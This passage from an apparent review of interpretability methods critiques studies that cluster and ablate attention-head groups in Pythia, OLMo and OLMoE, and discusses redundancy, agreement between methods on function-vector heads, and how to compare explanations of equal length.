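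For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight from one chosen token and whether it was above that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tended to be above their medians together, and a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into groups. The selection was partly supervised, because Xu used known types of head to choose the number of clusters and which group to test. In the "closure" test, Xu set the outputs of the whole group to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

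The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. The target logit in the table is the logit of the correct next token.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Average for random groups | Change in target logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 | Pass |
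| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 | Pass |
| Pythia, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 | Pass |
| OLMoE, ordinary | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 | Fail |

The OLMoE result shows why clustering isn't enough. Xu found no clear groups of heads when analysing all the ordinary texts together, but found some when analysing only texts that the model routed through similar MLPs. These groups matched known head types better than groups from random divisions of the texts did, by about three standard deviations. Yet ablating the chosen group improved the model's predictions on those texts (the figures in the table), and improved them even more on the others. The statistical pattern was real, but the heads didn't form a circuit that helped the model predict those texts.

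The passes are less conclusive than they look. The synthetic texts contained repeated patterns for the models to continue, but OLMo predicted the correct token only 1% of the time even before the ablation, so making its predictions worse is weak evidence of how a model continues patterns. On ordinary text, the groups that passed were all in the first few layers, while the random groups appear to come from the whole model. The groups may have passed partly because early heads matter more than later ones. The very large statistical scores that Xu reports also depend heavily on how similar the random groups happened to be, because there were only five.

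In Pythia, ablating the group on ordinary text lowered the target logit by 3.00 but barely changed the loss. Xu interprets this as redundancy, with later layers partly reconstructing what the group had written. There is a simpler possibility. Loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the target logit:

$$L = \ln \sum_t e^{z_t} - z_{\text{target}}$$

If the target logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell too. The group may have been raising many logits by a similar amount, which has little effect on the model's predictions. The model's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the group has some effect, but showing self-repair would require measuring how later components responded. A logit difference is a safer measure than the target logit, which is Xu's recommended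 main measure, because shifting all logits equally doesn't change the difference between them.

Xu also tested groups of heads at earlier stages of training. At one point, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a clear attention pattern, but ablating them didn't harm its predictions. In OLMo, ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy before they had learned to attend to the first token. An attention pattern can appear before or after the heads become important, so it isn't reliable evidence of a function.

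### Removing pieces together

Testing pieces one at a time can miss redundancy within a head, just as testing heads one at a time can miss redundancy between them. If either of two pieces is enough for a head to find names, the head will still find them when either piece is removed alone, but an account that omits both will fail.

Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since even 20 supposedly unimportant pieces can be combined in more than a million ways. Testing random combinations gives an estimate but can miss rare failures, so Bushnaq and colleagues also trained VPD against combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. A harmful combination may reveal a redundant mechanism, or it may reflect many small errors that add up only because the search selected them.

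### Agreement between runs and methods

Repeating a decomposition of the same model with a different random seed checks whether the pieces it finds depend on its random initialization. An SVD passes automatically because it involves no randomness, so this test is useful only for learned methods. Comparing pieces across separately trained models is harder because the coordinates of their residual streams have no common meaning, so directions can't be compared number by number. Researchers have to compare roles instead, such as which tokens a piece responds to, where it moves attention and which later components use its output.

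Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods rely on different assumptions. Two dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty, for example, may split a broad behaviour in the same artificial way. Jermyn and colleagues' comparison of single-head and multi-head transcoders was informative because it changed one such assumption.

Adler and colleagues show that two methods can both succeed yet agree little. They looked for heads whose outputs form a function vector, a vector that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to an unrelated prompt. One method ranked heads by how far their outputs on the task departed from the mean-field prediction. The other used patching to find heads that restored the correct answer on corrupted prompts.

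In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists of ten heads had only two or three in common. On a task about opposites, the better vector from each list produced the correct answer 79% and 82% of the time. On a task about capital cities, the mean-field heads succeeded 1% of the time and the patching heads 91%. The small overlap is unlikely to be due to random variation, because seven to ten of the mean-field heads stayed the same when the researchers changed the example prompts. In GPT-J, a larger model, the lists shared four to seven heads and worked about equally well.

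Different sets of heads can therefore produce the same behaviour, so a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique set. Adding a vector also only shows that the model can use that vector. The vector may work by a route that the model doesn't normally take, as in the patching illusion.

### Comparing accounts of equal length

A finer account can usually fit more data because it has more parts to choose from, so for a fair comparison with whole heads, both accounts should be the same length in bits. Naming the 26 heads of the IOI circuit out of GPT-2 small's 144 takes about 95 bits. The query-key matrices of those 144 heads have 9,216 singular directions in total, and 95 bits are enough to name only about eight of them.

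The finer account would pass if those eight directions predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts better than the 26 heads do. Alternatively, researchers could require equal accuracy and compare the lengths of the two accounts. A full comparison should also include the connections between parts, how strongly each part acts, and when it applies.

Learned features take more information to describe than singular directions, which anyone can calculate from the model's weights. A dictionary of 2,400 directions in GPT-2 small contains about 1.8 million numbers. That many would be excessive for explaining one task but could be reasonable if the same dictionary explained thousands of behaviours. Testing a decomposition on a single circuit can therefore underestimate its value, and ignoring the size of its dictionary overestimates it.

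A description in words can be tested on new text too. Luger and colleagues suggest that a person or another language model could check a precise description of a head against every example in a dataset and note where it fails. One could use the same procedure to compare a description of a whole head with equally long descriptions of its pieces, on text that wasn't used to write any of them.
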